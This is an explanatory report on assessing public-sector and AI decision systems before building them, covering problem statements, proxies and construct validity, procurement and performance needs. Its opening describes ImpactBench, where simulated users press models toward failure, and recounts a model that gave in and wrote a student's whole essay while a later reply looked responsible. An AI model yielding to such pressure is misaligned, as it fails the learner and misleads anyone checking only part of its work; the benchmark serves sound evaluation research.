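In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to measure effects on people more directly. They turned 26 benchmarks into 809 measures of behaviour. Some of the behaviours are helpful, such as encouraging a user to think a problem through, and others are harmful, such as discouraging contact with friends.

Each test is a conversation of up to six turns between the model and a simulated user, played by another language model. The simulated user has a personality, a goal and instructions to push the model towards failure. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, half with simulated teenagers and half with simulated adults.

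The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. Later it refused to invent citations, so a tester who read only that last reply would have thought the model was behaving responsibly.

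The simulated users were trying to cause failures, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use. The scoring also involves judgement. The majority view of outside experts matched the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but on four measures that several experts rated, any two of them agreed between 44% and 73% of the time.

ImpactBench's conversations involved no real people, so it measures behaviour that earlier research associates with benefit or harm, rather than whether anyone learned less or became lonelier. Measuring those outcomes would take a study of real users over time, just as the Wisconsin researchers had to look at whether students graduated, not only at the predictions.

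The meaning of a score also depends on the task. A tutoring product fails if it writes a student's essay, but an office assistant may be built to write complete drafts. A company must decide which product it is building before it can tell which of the 809 measures apply.

Common practice in the field makes such decisions easy to skip. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which 21.7% did not define what they were meant to measure, and only 16% included any statistical test of the benchmark itself.

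### What only measurement can find

Discussion also can't establish how often a model fails. A committee can worry that a sepsis model will miss patients with sepsis, but it can't learn that the model misses 67% of them without measuring. A hospital's decision whether to use the model at all could depend on that figure.

Measurement can also show that a reasonable guess is wrong. In Wisconsin, the predictions were more accurate for non-White pupils, not less accurate as one might have expected, and this could have put those pupils at a disadvantage. Among pupils with a real 80% chance of graduating, White pupils had a score of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6, which is closer to the truth. But a lower score means a higher priority, so a school that worked through the list in order would reach the White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk. This would have been hard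 to predict from the design.

ImpactBench also found, unexpectedly, that the models did much worse with simulated teenagers than with adults on some measures, even though they did better on average. The average alone would not have shown that, with teenagers, the models were 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps the user could try alone and 10 points more likely to claim thoughts or feelings about the user.

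Early assessment should therefore determine what people measure later. Ziosi and colleagues make a related point about risk planning, the first stage of standard risk management, when people decide which impacts count and how to judge success. If nobody makes these choices deliberately, evaluators will tend to measure whatever is easiest.

Before a model that finds underpaid households is developed, the benefits office could write down that success means more money reaching those households. It would then need to record how many people the model finds, how many respond to the letter and how much each receives, with separate figures for groups such as disabled claimants. If the model finds people but few respond, the office will know to fix the letter.

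Planning early also makes better evidence possible. About 7,150 Wisconsin pupils in each grade received the high-risk label every year. If schools had had tutoring places for half of them and had filled those places by lottery, comparing the two halves would have measured the effect of offering tutoring to within about 2 percentage points either way, given a graduation rate of around 70%. The study of the labels had a margin of error of nearly 7 points because it had to rely on the few pupils near a cut-off.

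A measurement plan written this early can cover only the harms someone has already thought of. The office should therefore keep part of its testing budget for people who did not write the plan, and let them look for failures it does not cover.

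## Stating the problem and comparing the alternatives

An early assessment starts with a written problem statement, because nobody can plan what to measure without knowing what the project is for. The statement covers the goal, the decision the system would change, who makes that decision now, what action follows from it, and what would count as success. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide for US public agencies, also advises recording a baseline and a target, so that an agency can tell later whether anything has improved.

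Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year and does not know how many it pays wrongly. Staff recheck a random sample of 500 past applications and find 50 wrong payments. Five involved fraud. The other 45 were too low, 30 because the applicant misread a question on the form and 15 because the office made a mistake. At that rate, the office makes about 1,000 wrong payments a year: 100 from fraud, 600 from applicants' mistakes and 300 from its own.

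With a sample this small, the true number of fraud cases could be from about 30 to 230 a year, and a recheck may miss well-hidden fraud. But the range for form mistakes is roughly 400 to 850, so they are probably the more common problem.

A manager who has not seen these figures might write, "We lose money to wrong payments and need AI to find fraud." This settles on a cause and a technology before anyone has looked for either. It leaves out what would happen to the people the system flags, and it contains no figure that would let anyone conclude later that the project had failed. A better statement would be:

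> Each year about 600 of our 10,000 applicants receive less than the law entitles them to, because they misread questions about income and household. Caseworkers process these forms without noticing. We want to catch or prevent the mistakes before the first payment and bring them down to 200 a year within two years, without making anyone wait longer for a decision.

If the office reaches this target, another random sample of 500 should contain about 10 form mistakes instead of 30. Fraud would need a separate statement, because almost every part of it would be different:

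| | Find fraud | Prevent mistakes on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop paying people who lie | Pay applicants what the law allows |
| Decision the system would change | Whom to investigate | Whom to phone before the first payment |
| Who decides now | Investigators, mostly acting on tips | Nobody, since caseworkers accept the form as written |
| Action that follows | An investigation, and perhaps a stopped payment | A short call to correct the form |
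| Success | More fraud findings that survive appeal | Fewer underpayments in the next random sample |
| Harm from a wrong flag | An honest family faces an investigation or loses income | A family answers an unnecessary call |
| Harm from a missed case | The office keeps paying someone who lied | A family keeps receiving too little |

A fraud detection system can do a great deal of harm by flagging legitimate claims as fraudulent. Srinivasan and Laird describe one that California's Employment Development Department bought during the COVID-19 pandemic. It led the department to invalidate 1.1 million benefit claims, more than half of which were legitimate.

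### Comparing the options

An agency should compare a proposed AI system with everything else it could do about the same problem. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is usually to follow manual rules and rely on staff judgement. For fraud, Srinivasan and Laird list several alternatives to AI, including simple rules that flag odd data, better software for human reviewers, public education and two-factor authentication. They offer the list as a starting point, so an agency still has to find out how well each option would work.

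In the example below, each form mistake costs a household $600 a year, and a phone call costs the office $15. One-off costs are spread over five years: $50,000 for the rule, $200,000 for the policy change and $1 million for the model.

| Option | Yearly cost | Mistakes corrected or prevented | Extra money for households | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Simple rule: phone the 800 applicants whose answers conflict | $22,000 | 240 | $144,000 | $122,000 |
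| More staff: phone all 10,000 applicants | $150,000 | 480 | $288,000 | $138,000 |
| Change of policy: accept a tax return instead of monthly income estimates | $40,000 | 360 | $216,000 | $176,000 |
| Model: phone the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores | $215,000 | 420 | $252,000 | $37,000 |

The model looks worthwhile when compared only with current practice, but each of the other options brings a larger net gain. The model would be worth even less after the policy change, which would leave 240 mistakes. If the model caught the same 70% of those, it would bring households about $101,000 a year and cost more than $200,000.

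The ranking depends on values as well as costs. In the table, a dollar paid to a household counts the same as a dollar of the office's budget. If the office valued the household's dollar at more than about $1.53, phoning everyone would rank above the policy change.

The best choice also depends on scale. For a national agency with a million applications, the same rates and the same one-off costs, the model would bring a net gain of about $23.5 million a year, compared with $21.6 million for the change of policy and $13.8 million for phoning everyone. That agency should probably both change the policy and build the model, since the model would still catch 16,800 of the mistakes that remained after the policy change.

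The most important assumption to check is that the model would catch many more mistakes than the simple rule. Liu and colleagues cite the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used a long-running study of children to predict outcomes such as eviction, job loss and school grades. Overall, the machine learning models did about as well as simple benchmarks that used a few well-chosen facts. Because simple predictors also cost much less to own and run, Liu and colleagues recommend them as a standard comparison.

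### The Situate AI Guidebook

An assessor working alone could fill in both tables and still miss something a caseworker would notice at once. The Situate AI Guidebook is a set of questions and a procedure for discussing a proposal as a group. Kawakami and colleagues developed it over eight months with 32 participants: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers (some of them social work students with field experience) and 11 community advocates.

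Participants first suggested questions of their own and then commented on those from earlier sessions. The result was 132 questions under four headings:

| Heading | Questions | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool worked perfectly, what problems might it create elsewhere? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people it affects take legal action? |
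| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance factors | 24 | Who will monitor the tool, and what would an ideal team look like? |

One developer's experience shows why the question about a perfect tool is useful. Leaders had asked for a model "to find fraud where there wasn't already suspicion of fraud", and the developer felt they saw it as a "cool thing we could do". The developer expected the model to produce more referrals than the agency could investigate. In that case, better predictions would not have helped, because the agency had too few investigators.

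In the proposed procedure, a facilitator chooses one or more headings and invites people who know about them. Technical staff may be able to answer the data questions alone, but the legal and societal questions also need lawyers, frontline workers and community members. Participants don't have to answer all 132 questions. For goals and intended use, for example, Kawakami and colleagues recommend 19 of the 52, and participants can swap in others. The facilitator records disagreements and turns unanswered questions into tasks for a later session.

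Afterwards the facilitator writes a report that gives a recommendation, the reasons for it, the tasks that remain, and the main counter-arguments with a reply to each. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments online and at public meetings. An early version of the process required participants to agree on a recommendation, but agency staff considered this impractical. Recording disagreement is probably better anyway, since a forced consensus could hide an objection that later turns out to matter.

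It is still unclear whether the guidebook leads to better decisions. Participants helped write the questions and judged them important, but the study did not follow any agency through a real decision. The agencies planned pilots, but no results appear to have been published, and in December 2025 the project page, *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), still labelled the first version a work in progress. Agencies can use the guidebook as a source of good questions, but they should not treat a completed session as evidence that a project is safe.

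### Predicting a problem and knowing how to fix it

A problem statement names an action because an accurate prediction may not show which action would help. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because umbrellas reliably keep people dry. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know not only how ill the patient will become, but also whether the patient would do better with the drug than without it.

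In the benefits office, let Y be 1 if an applicant receives a wrong payment and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is the result if nobody phones the applicant, Y(1) is the result if somebody does, and X is what the office knows from the application. The office could rank applicants in two ways:

Risk = E[Y(0) | X]

Benefit of a call = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

The first is the chance of a wrong payment without a call, and the second is how much a call would reduce that chance. (E stands for the average among applicants with the same X.)

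Suppose the office has time for 500 calls. Among its applicants, 500 are self-employed and have a 40% risk of a wrong payment, which a call lowers only to 35% because their income is hard to determine. Another 500 have recently moved in with relatives and have a 20% risk, which a call lowers to 5% by clearing up one confusing question. Calling the people at highest risk would prevent 25 wrong payments, while calling those who would benefit most would prevent 75, and a more accurate risk score would not close this gap.

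Something similar happened in a US programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 and required those likely to stay on benefits longest to use employment services. According to Liu and colleagues, one study found that its model predicted time on benefits better than earlier models in other states. But the predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services. Wisconsin's schools may have had a similar problem, with accurate labels but no clear way to act on them.

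Ranking by risk can still be the right choice. If a cash grant prevents homelessness for almost everyone who receives it, a county only needs to predict who would lose their home without one. An agency may also decide that the worst-off should come first even if others would gain more, and Liu and colleagues accept this as a moral reason if the agency states it openly.

Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because the office can never see the same applicant both with and without a call. The most reliable method is to phone a randomly chosen group and compare its error rate with everyone else's. The office can do this before it commissions a model. If the calls make little difference, there is no reason to build a model to target them.

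#### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a broader case against using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications of this kind, and examined eight influential ones. They identify seven recurring flaws:

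- Good predictions may lead to bad decisions. A judge who sets higher bail because of a predicted offence may make that offence more likely.
- The target variable may be a poor proxy for the goal, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to represent how much care the patient needs.
- The training data may not match the place where people use the system. In some areas that used one pre-trial risk score, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, which led to too many detentions.
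- Future events in people's lives are hard to predict. Epic said that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the ranking measure used in Wisconsin, but outside researchers measured 0.63.
- A system may work less well for some groups, and equalising its statistics may leave the underlying inequality in place.
- Letting people properly contest decisions takes time and money, which reduces the promised savings. In the Netherlands, authorities using a fraud algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many on the basis of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge.
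- People may respond to the incentives that a score creates. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given some patients less reason to look after their own, because those whose kidneys failed younger were more likely to receive a transplant.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can show how a particular system avoids these flaws. The 2024 journal version has a somewhat different thesis, that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". An assessor can test this thesis more easily, since developers usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

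The review cannot show how common the flaws are, because Wang and colleagues picked the eight systems for their impact. Several of the flaws also affect decisions made without machine learning. A caseworker may rely on a poor proxy, and a fixed rule may be hard to appeal, as it was in Michigan. The presumption against prediction is therefore most useful as a reason to demand evidence from the developer. The office should then compare that evidence with evidence about the alternatives.

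A model that finds mistakes in forms already submitted falls outside the definition, since it does not predict the future. It also avoids some of the difficulty, because a caseworker can check a flag with one call. But its training data may still come from a different place, and it may still work less well for some groups.

### When an agency buys the system

So far the benefits office has been free to choose its problem. But many public bodies buy finished systems, and the vendor has usually already decided what the system predicts, which data it learns from and what counts as good performance. If an office asks for "fraud analytics", vendors will offer it that, even if most of the office's errors come from a confusing form.

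*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. Cities buy AI through the same long-standing procedures they use for pencils and school buses. Their employees often know less about a product than its vendor does and have little leverage to demand changes. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and large cities were over-represented, so the results may not hold for smaller governments.

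The office should therefore put its problem statement in the tender, the document that invites vendors to bid. It can describe the 600 form mistakes and the target of 200, and leave open whether the answer involves AI. It can ask each bidder:

- What does the system predict or produce, and what should staff do with the result?
- Which data did the vendor use to build it, and how similar are those people to our applicants?
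- What evidence shows that it improved results elsewhere, and compared with what?
- Can we test it on our own rechecked applications before signing?
- Who can change its settings, and will the vendor tell us about changes?

Srinivasan and Laird would treat a vendor's refusal to answer as a warning sign, even if the vendor says the information is proprietary. A small office may struggle to insist on answers by itself, but it can join other agencies in demanding them. Srinivasan and Laird also report that, as of March 2025, Virginia required agencies to determine that AI was the best of several options before using it.

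A vendor that has worked with many agencies may understand the problem better than the office does, so the tender should let bidders propose and defend a different formulation. For example, a bidder might use other agencies' records to show that most applicants who misread the form had used a poor translation. The office could then check its own sample and correct the translation without buying anything else.

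Safeguards in the tender process do not apply to tools that staff can obtain without a tender. Johnson and colleagues found that cost thresholds let city employees acquire cheap or free AI without the usual purchasing checks. A free chatbot that drafts benefit decisions could affect as many people as an expensive fraud model, so an agency should base its requirement for a problem statement on what a tool will do, regardless of price.

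## Choosing what the system will predict

A good problem statement can still lead to a harmful model if the model learns to predict the wrong thing. The statement names a concept, such as fraud, need or ability, but the model's target variable is usually a proxy for it. Construct validity is the degree to which the proxy captures the concept.

A team has to decide both what to use as a proxy and how to measure it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to represent the quality of an employee, and measures past salary as the average over the last three years. Someone who earned $60,000 in one of those years and spent the other two caring for a child would average $20,000 if the employer counts the unpaid years as zero.

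Measurement can go wrong even when the concept seems simple. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month period. If one monthly salary of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and the next on 29 April, the system could count them as one month's income of £2,000 and cut the May payment. The developers might have noticed this if they had checked whether a claimant's measured income changed with the starting date of the period.

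Some targets are much safer than others. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a clinically defined disease that leaves visible signs in the retina. There is a biological reason to expect a model to detect it in photographs of the eye.

Testing a model's accuracy against a bad proxy will not normally reveal that the proxy is bad. More data cannot fix a poor target either, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, because extra examples only make the model better at predicting the wrong thing.

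### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known harmful proxy comes from health care in the United States. Many hospitals there run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

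The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward for the programme any patient who scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider the programme.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared these scores with what happened in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict:

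| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An evaluator who checked the predictions against costs would have found little sign of racial bias. But Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

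The two comparisons differ because hospitals spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to find transport or childcare, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' need.

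#### Changing the target

In the study's most quoted result, a simulation that removed the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. It ranked health by the conditions patients actually had, which a real model could only estimate. The figure therefore shows how large the disparity was, but does not predict what a model with a better target would achieve.

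For that, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target:

| Target | Share of all costs among the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
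| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although it stayed well below 46.5%. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the total cost. Even if a hospital wants to save money, predicting avoidable cost or health suits these programmes better than predicting total cost, because they work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care.

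The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Human review had done little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their statistical test this difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each group of similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

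The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The new targets also still rely on the hospitals' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help. That assumption may be wrong for the same reason that the benefits office's riskiest applicants gained least from a phone call.

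An assessor could have found the main problem before anyone built the algorithm. Insurers and hospitals already had records of diagnoses and costs, so an assessor who suspected that access to care affects cost could have compared the cost of care for equally ill Black and White patients.

### Seven aspects of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Their examples include the cost of care, scores that rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and income as a proxy for socioeconomic status:

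| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content validity | Does the proxy cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Cost reflects access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
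| Discriminant validity | Is it also measuring something else? | Only 18% of patients selected for extra help were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to construct it? | Black and White patients with equal predicted costs had unequal health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know about the concept? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but wealthy students are an exception |
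| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Some teachers began teaching to the test |

Validity is a matter of degree, so an assessor has to judge whether the evidence for a proxy is good enough for the decision at hand. A rough measure of reading ability may be fine for choosing which lessons to improve, but not for deciding which children a school admits.

Two measures can agree and still both be wrong. Two scores that both use arrests to measure crime will tend to agree, even though both leave out crimes that led to no arrest. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* also warns that several indicators may agree because they share the same institutional bias.

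A comparison with records from a different institution is more convincing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a child welfare tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Its developers found that children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. The finding supports the proxy, because a hospital visit does not depend on the welfare agency's decision to remove a child. It does not rule out bias, since a family's access to care also affects who goes to hospital.

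### How data scientists choose a target

Measurement theory assumes that researchers define a concept first and then collect data to measure it. Data scientists usually have to work with data collected for another purpose. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about their past projects and a hypothetical task. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand.

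The data scientists weighed validity against how well a model could predict the target, how simple it was, what resources it needed, and whether it would work in other places. They were often flexible about validity, but several had fixed requirements for predictive performance. One would go ahead only if a model scored at least 0.7 on the ranking measure used in Wisconsin. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that performance is easier to enforce because it can be expressed as a single number, while validity requires judgement.

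When a target failed to meet their requirements, the data scientists had five ways of changing it:

- They borrowed a target from an earlier project. One team that scored essays borrowed a standard performance measure in the same way, and got a model that almost never gave the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays dozens of times trying to get it.
- They combined several outcomes. One data scientist measured work ethic by comparing students' school grades with the grades that their test scores predicted.
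- They replaced one outcome with another. A project on complications of diabetes switched from heart disease to kidney disease because heart disease was hard to predict. But the model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new target, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful.
- They used a cheap measure after checking it against a better one. A maths tutoring company estimated reading ability from an early lesson, and checked the estimates against test scores from the few schools that shared them.
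- They adjusted the definition. One data scientist worked with a vet through 20 to 30 versions of a rule for identifying animals with a disease.

Some of these compromises were sensible. The tutoring company could have tested more children, but that would have taken time away from lessons. Other compromises had less to do with quality. One data scientist gave up a richer measure of student engagement because colleagues distrusted it when it showed that their new features had not helped.

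Only one of the 15 described dropping a project over a flaw that no change of target could fix. The model was meant to find general clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so the test results were weak evidence about everyone else who came to the clinic. A performance threshold would not have caught this flaw, because the model predicted the test results well.

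The participants came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own work, so we cannot tell from the interviews how often such compromises cause harm. Guerdan and colleagues don't want to replace improvisation with rigid planning, because working directly with the data sometimes led to solutions that nobody would have planned. An assessor can therefore let the team change its target, provided the team explains each change and repeats the validity check.

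### When the right target is missing

Sometimes the available data contain no acceptable proxy. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, reviewed ten papers that presented AI tools for clinical decisions, all based on the text of patient records. In three of them, the target did not match the clinical goal:

| Clinical goal | What the model learned to predict | What was missing |
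|---|---|---|
| Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by official criteria | The priority that staff had given earlier referrals | Staff had not always followed the criteria |
| Detect more depression among cancer patients | Recorded diagnoses of depression | Patients whose depression nobody had diagnosed |
| Find the best treatment for lower back pain | The treatment to which patients were referred | Whether the treatment worked |

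The difficulty is clearest in the depression tool. Its developers wanted to help patients whom doctors overlook, but the training data labelled those patients as not depressed. The developers tried several other proxies and found none good enough for the final model.

All three teams discussed these problems in their papers. They continued because their tools could serve other purposes, such as saving staff time or showing that an extra source of data improved predictions. They were less candid in their summaries. The back pain paper's abstract includes the phrase "suggesting optimal treatments for individual patients", although the researchers did not know which treatments had worked best.

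Kernahan and colleagues accept that research on an imperfect prototype can still be worthwhile, as long as its limits are clear. Ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is. Some teams do stop when the target can't be measured, which Chappidi and Singh list among the causes of abandonment.

Kernahan and colleagues recommend that teams define success and the conditions for stopping before they start designing. The back pain team could have agreed to stop unless it could find out how patients fared after treatment. Without such a rule, a team can keep switching to an easier goal, as happened when saving time replaced improving care.

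### A validity check

Coston and colleagues suggest that a team should imagine an oracle who can answer any question about the future, and write down what it would ask. The team then compares that question with the outcomes in its data. They offer this as part of a sketch for a longer set of questions, which they had not yet tested with practitioners. The following check combines their questions with ideas from Jacobs and Wallach:

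1. Name the concept by writing down the question for the oracle.
2. Name the proxy, including who recorded it and why.
3. List the people who are missing from the records or have the wrong label.
4. Ask what else drives the proxy, including earlier decisions by the organisation itself.
5. Compare at least two candidate targets, preferably on the same past cases.

Suppose a manager at the benefits office still wants a fraud model. The question for the oracle might be, "Is this person getting money by deliberately giving false information?" The obvious proxy is a past finding of fraud, but the office can make one only about someone it has investigated, and its investigators act mostly on tips. The findings record whom the office investigated and judged guilty rather than whom it overpaid.

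A Dutch project had a similar target. According to *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020), its data labelled people as unlawful recipients of welfare if a municipality had demanded money back, and everyone else as lawful. Welfare payments stopped after a finding, so a model might learn to recognise past cases by the resulting drop in income, which would not help it find new ones.

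#### Who is missing or mislabelled

Suppose the office serves two districts with equal amounts of fraud, but most tips concern people in the north:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People who commit fraud | 50 | 50 |
| People who commit fraud and have a finding against them | 40 | 10 |
| Honest people with a finding against them | 8 | 2 |
| Total findings | 48 | 12 |

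The records make fraud look four times as common in the north. A model that reproduced them exactly would flag ten honest people and miss half of those who commit fraud.

It would still pass a common fairness test. It would flag everyone with a finding and nobody without one, so its error rates would be zero in both districts. But it would catch 80% of the people who actually committed fraud in the north and 20% in the south. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that fairness tests of this kind can be meaningless or misleading when the target is the source of discrimination.

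The office would not know the true figures in this table, but it could see from its files that it had investigated far more people in one district. Lenders have a similar gap in their records, because they learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. In one study that Coston and colleagues cite, testing models only on approved applicants substantially underestimated the disparities among all applicants.

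#### What else drives the proxy

Tips may depend on how neighbours feel about a family. Findings may depend on how busy the investigators are, or whether a claimant understood a letter and knew how to appeal. Each of these could lead the model to flag people for something other than fraud.

Past help can distort a target too. If a caseworker phoned an applicant and corrected the form, the records show a correct payment. A model trained on those records may predict that similar forms are unlikely to lead to payment errors, and the office may then stop making the calls that prevented them. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) traces many such mismatches to the fact that decision makers usually want to know what would happen under a particular choice, while the data record what did happen.

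#### Comparing two targets

Instead of past findings, the office could use the results of rechecking a random sample of applications:

| | Past fraud finding | Wrong payment found in a random recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have a positive label | Only people whom the office investigated | Anyone who applied |
| Likely mistakes | Unreported fraud, and honest people who did not appeal | Well-hidden fraud, and errors by the staff who recheck |
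| What else drives it | Tips, workload and access to appeals | How carefully staff recheck |
| Does it record underpayments? | No | Yes |
| Cost | Already on file | Staff time for every case |

The random recheck is the better target, but it may be too expensive to use for predicting fraud. The existing sample of 500 applications contains only five fraud cases. If each recheck costs $30, extending the sample to 5,000 would cost another $135,000 and bring the total to about 50 fraud cases, which is still very few for training a model. The larger sample would also contain about 300 mistakes on the form.

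The office might therefore have a workable target for form mistakes but not for fraud. If so, it should leave fraud to its investigators for now, and could ask them to examine some randomly chosen cases each year in addition to following up tips. This would show how much fraud the tips miss, even if the office never builds a model.

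## Estimating whether the system could perform well enough

A model can have a sound target and still predict it too badly to be worth using. Before anyone builds the model, an assessor can compare how well it needs to perform with how well it is likely to perform on the available data. Saxena and colleagues call a gap between the two an "AI mismatch" and offer a method for spotting one early.

By performance they mean how well the model helps with the human task, which a test score may not show.

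### How good is good enough?

Some tasks require far better performance than others. Yildirim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Design Resources to Scaffold the Ideation of AI Concepts*, collected 40 AI features that recur across commercial products. For each one they judged how well it must work before users find it useful, and how much expertise a person would need to do the same task. Four of the features show the extremes:

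| | Moderate performance is enough (below 90% accuracy) | Excellent performance is necessary (above 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task for an expert | Translating a text | Detecting cancer in a scan |
| Easy task for a person | Counting someone's steps | Matching a face to unlock a phone |

Of the 40 features, 25 needed only moderate performance, and few were expert tasks that needed excellent performance. But people inventing new uses for AI tend to choose such expert tasks. When Yildirim and colleagues asked intensive care staff and data scientists for ideas, most of the suggestions were for tasks that were hard even for specialists and needed near-perfect predictions. One was to find the right dose of sedative for a patient on a ventilator, where too little causes pain and too much can cause delirium.

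At a second workshop, the researchers first showed examples of moderately accurate AI that people already found useful. This time the team came up with ideas that were both valuable and fairly easy to build, such as predicting which medicines current patients would need and ordering them in advance. Both workshops drew on the same team of 22, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The collection has survivorship bias because it contains features that companies kept selling and omits moderately accurate products that failed. It also measures usefulness to users, who may not be the people at risk. For example, the 40 features include deepfakes and risk scores for child welfare.

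### The AI Mismatches method

Saxena and colleagues started from Yildirim's grid and added the risk of harm. They studied 774 cases, of which 261 were harmful, 64 were widely used applications and 449 were industry case studies. They drew the harmful cases from 478 reports in two incident databases and earlier research, merging similar ones. Five researchers placed each case on the grid, noted possible causes of trouble, and grouped these causes in weekly meetings over 12 months. About 28 outside researchers, data scientists and designers commented on the results.

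The outcome was seven matrices. Each is a three-by-three grid that sets one factor against another, with colours from red for the highest risk to blank for the lowest. A team discusses where its idea belongs on three core matrices, and uses four supporting ones when it is unsure:

| Matrix | Question for the team | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance (core) | Can the model do the task well enough to be useful? | Face recognition works well for unlocking a phone, but much less well on street cameras, where light and angles vary |
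| Disparate performance (core) | Will it work worse for some groups, and how much does that matter? | Software that labels female doctors as nurses could call both "medical professionals" |
| Cost of errors (core) | How often will it be wrong, and how bad will that be? | A listener can skip a badly chosen song, but a car's mistake at high speed can kill |
| Data quality (supporting) | Are the data good enough for this task? | Film recommendations can tolerate messy data, while medical diagnosis cannot |
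| Model unobservables (supporting) | Which important facts are missing from the data? | A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, but a model does not |
| Expectation of errors (supporting) | Do users expect mistakes, and can they tolerate them? | People who use creative tools may welcome an odd result |
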